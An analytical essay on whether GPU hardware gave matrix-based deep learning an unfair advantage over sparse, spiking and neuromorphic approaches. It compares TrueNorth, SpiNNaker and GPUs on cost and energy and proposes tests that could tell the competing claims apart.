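The most successful networks since 2012 have consisted mainly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do especially well. In *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025) argue that this fit helped the networks succeed, because methods that suit the available chips are easier to scale up and so get better results. Several of them work for Normal Computing, which develops unconventional chips, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

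On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe a feedback loop in which hardware favours matrix methods, those methods dominate research, and companies then build even more specialised chips for them. Researchers also recast other problems as matrix multiplications to benefit from decades of work on compilers.

One of Hooker's examples is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. This made the idea hard to test at scale, but it isn't evidence that capsule networks would have won on a chip that suited them.

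Sparse networks also run inefficiently on GPUs. If a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons keeps 5 per cent of its connections, it has about 840,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. A GPU that multiplies the full matrix, zeros included, does 20 times as much arithmetic as the layer needs. Hooker expected chip designers to fix this because researchers agreed that sparsity was useful. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has circuits that skip two weights in every group of four, but this at most doubles the speed, and researchers have to make their networks fit the pattern.

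Running a sparse or spiking network on a GPU can show whether it is accurate, but reveals less about how efficient it could be, because the GPU may run it wastefully. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) describes spiking networks that changed their own connections during training on a GPU. With at least 5 per cent of the possible input connections, they were as accurate as fully connected networks on two small datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of hand gestures. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes large language models with spikes that run on GPUs because the method combines all the time steps into one. The GPU's clock keeps running whether or not there are spikes, so most of the possible energy saving is lost.

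Jason Eshraghian, a neuromorphic engineer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, writes in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that brilliant ideas from neuroscience "get lost because they don't map onto GPUs". But he adds that some neuromorphic principles, such as sparsity, are already in products that run on ordinary chips.

Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, blames GPUs for the spread of the Transformer from language to images, where it needed far more training data than convolutional networks to do well. This is weak evidence of crowding out, because GPUs also ran convolutional networks very well. Seol accepts that the hardware lottery does not prove the alternatives were better.

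Early hardware also favoured all-or-nothing neurons. LeCun notes that from the 1950s to the 1980s, most models used neurons with only two possible outputs, largely because multiplication took so much computation. Backpropagation needed neurons with continuous outputs, which became practical only when workstations approached a million multiplications and additions per second. The earlier neurons were simpler than spiking ones because they had no timing, but they had the same problem with derivatives.

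### The case that matrix networks won fairly

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also present the opposing argument, which draws on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that the methods which gain most from extra computing power eventually win. On this view, deep learning earned its position by improving as networks and datasets grew. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg are not fully persuaded, because researchers have had few chances to test how other methods would scale on hardware suited to those methods.

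Beren Millidge, who has worked on large-scale machine learning and analogue hardware, argued against the hardware lottery in a 2023 essay, though he said he was putting the case more strongly than he believed it. He thinks brains and deep networks learn in much the same way, by using a large, loosely structured network to predict their input. In his view, they look different mainly because they run on different hardware. A brain uses very little power and learns from one experience at a time, so sparse connections and infrequent signals suit it. A GPU uses far more power but works best on dense matrices. Any sparse network is also a dense network in which most weights are zero, so a dense network can learn the same thing with more computation.

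If Millidge is right, different chips would have changed the cost of AI more than its abilities. He accepts that researchers have explored brain-like hardware much less, so it is unclear how much cheaper that hardware could have made AI. The similarities he finds between brains and deep networks are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers have mostly compared brains with the networks that GPUs run well.

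LeCun bases his objection on 60 years of neural-network history, which he says shows that "specialized hardware does not enable new methods". The Bell Labs chips ran convolutional networks he had already developed in software, and the first TPU ran kinds of networks Google already used. He says earlier neural-network hardware failed partly because it was inflexible or served network types with no proven practical use, and he includes SpiNNaker in that criticism.

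Whether LeCun's lesson holds depends on what counts as specialised. Thompson and Spanuth count GPUs as specialised, and GPUs helped very deep networks succeed. LeCun also notes that neurons in the brain average about 2 per cent of their maximum activity, and that event-driven chips could save a lot of power if artificial networks became similarly inactive.

### Dai's question and Cannell's answer

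Wei Dai suggested in the 2015 discussion with Cannell that neuromorphic chips might lag behind GPUs only in manufacturing. The neuromorphic chip HICANN used a 180 nm process, while GPUs used 28 nm. Dai wrote that neuromorphic hardware should be far cheaper per neural event if it caught up in process technology and economies of scale.

Cannell replied that TrueNorth already used a 28 nm process and had about as many transistors as a GPU. By his figures, it held 256 times as many synapses as HICANN in the same area, while the newer process accounted for about a 40-fold difference in transistor density. He guessed that a 28 nm HICANN would be about as dense as TrueNorth. This is plausible because HICANN's synapses are four-bit and TrueNorth's are one-bit, which explains most of the remaining sixfold gap, although analogue circuits usually shrink less than digital ones. Cannell also expected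 neuromorphic chips to win in the long term, which narrowed his disagreement with Dai.

His comparison controls for the process and the number of transistors. It leaves out economies of scale, which were half of Dai's condition, but we can estimate their effect by comparing only the cost of silicon and electricity. TrueNorth has 268 million synapses and normally updates its neurons 1,000 times a second, so it handles at most 268 billion connections per second, even counting the inactive ones. A K80 card can handle as many connections per second as 16 TrueNorth chips.

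| | 16 TrueNorth chips | One K80 card |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon, at the 2016 wafer price with half the chips faulty | $1,900 | $300 |
| Electricity for four years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | About $10 | $1,050 |
| Total | About $1,900 | $1,350 |

Mass production would therefore have made TrueNorth roughly as cheap as a GPU per connection. Counting boards, cooling and the GPU's memory, which the estimate leaves out, would help TrueNorth. But the estimate helps TrueNorth even more by treating a one-bit switch as equal to a multiplication of 32-bit numbers.

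The comparison also doesn't account for how much longer GPUs and their training methods had been in development. IBM had built only small prototypes before TrueNorth, while Nvidia had refined its GPUs over many generations. Researchers had been improving backpropagation since the 1980s, but Esser and colleagues did not publish their method for training convolutional networks for TrueNorth until two years after IBM announced the chip. A second or third TrueNorth, with better software, might have been much more competitive.

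### A fairer test on brain simulation

Simulating a piece of brain is a better test of Dai's suggestion, because several groups have run the same spiking model on different machines. The model has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, and represents the tissue under one square millimetre of the brain's surface. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects the results.

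| System | Year | Process node | Main chips | Time to simulate one second | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 2018 | 130 nm | 288 | 20 s | 4.4 µJ |
| V100 GPU | 2018 | 12 nm | 1 | 1.8 s | 0.47 µJ |
| SpiNNaker, improved software | 2019 | 130 nm | 576 | 1 s | 0.60 µJ |
| RTX 4090 GPU | 2023 | 5 nm | 1 | 0.27 s | 0.074 µJ |
| neuroAIx (FPGAs) | 2023 | 28 nm | 35 | 0.05 s | 0.048 µJ |

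At first GPUs won even on this task. Knight and Nowotny (2018), in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*, reported that GPUs used up to 14 times less energy than SpiNNaker. But the model needed shorter time steps and denser connections than SpiNNaker's designers had planned for. According to *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, the first version put only 80 neurons on each core and ran 20 times slower than real time so that every step would finish. A year later, better software ran the model in real time on twice as many of the same chips, using about a seventh of the energy per event. This is strong evidence that early comparisons can underrate a chip whose software is immature.

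Senk and colleagues also estimate SpiNNaker's running time on a newer process, assuming that it falls with the square of the node. At 12 nm, SpiNNaker would need 1 × (12/130)² = 0.0085 seconds, about 200 times as fast as the V100. That figure is much too generous, because node names are not true lengths and the SpiNNaker machine had 576 chips. A V100 is about eight times the size of a SpiNNaker chip, so for the same area of silicon, SpiNNaker would be about three times as fast.

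The case for neuromorphic chips is stronger on energy. Senk and colleagues expect SpiNNaker2, made at 22 nm, to be about ten times as efficient as the original. It would then use 0.06 microjoules per event, about an eighth of the V100's figure. BrainScaleS uses 0.012 microjoules per event despite its 180 nm process, though only a reduced version of the model fits on a wafer. Dai was therefore probably right that process technology hid a large energy advantage in simulating brains. There is no comparable result for training networks to recognise images or write text.

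### What equal investment might have bought

With more money, neuromorphic designers would have had newer manufacturing processes, more attempts and better software. They would still have faced the drawbacks of giving every connection its own circuit, unless they had abandoned that approach, as IBM later did with NorthPole.

Google's TPU suggests that the same money would have achieved more in an ordinary neural accelerator than in a spiking chip. Within 15 months, Google had built a chip that beat its GPUs at inference, while TrueNorth, made on the same 28 nm process, came out of a programme that had started in 2008. But the TPU ran networks that researchers had spent years developing on GPUs, while the makers of spiking chips had to develop training methods as well as hardware. Spiking chips would therefore still have been at a disadvantage if spending had been equal on chips alone.

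### Evidence that could separate the two claims

If GPUs rescued neural networks, the same networks should work on CPUs when researchers can afford enough of them. Google's 1,000-machine system fits this prediction because it learned features similar to those Coates and colleagues later got from GPUs. Such results help explain the delay before 2012, but they aren't evidence about spiking or sparse networks.

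To test whether GPUs crowded out a better method, researchers would need to compare dense, sparse and spiking networks at several sizes, with the same training data and equal effort on tuning. They would count only useful operations, excluding a sparse network's multiplications by zero. The claim would hold if sparse or spiking networks made fewer errors for the same number of operations and kept that lead as they grew, while better results from dense networks would mean that dense networks had won on merit.

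A second test would run each network on the chip that suits it best, with both chips made on the same process. Aifer and colleagues propose two ratios, one for time and one for energy, that divide what a task takes on the best conventional chip by what it takes on the new one. They count a method as efficient on the new chip if either ratio is above 1, but suggest that a stricter test could require both, because a designer can often improve one by worsening the other. Equal accuracy with lower energy use would support the idea that spiking networks could have done as well, even if they were no better at learning. Results so far come close to this on small sensing tasks, but nobody has run such a test at the scale of a leading language model.

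Phones provide some indirect evidence that the dominance of GPUs was not the only thing holding spiking chips back. Large GPUs never fitted into phones, and low power matters more there than in a data centre, yet phone makers chose ordinary neural accelerators over spiking chips. But developers trained the phones' networks on GPUs, and Xu and colleagues note that even networks for neuromorphic chips often start out on GPUs or TPUs. The choice of training hardware could therefore have influenced the choice of chip for phones.
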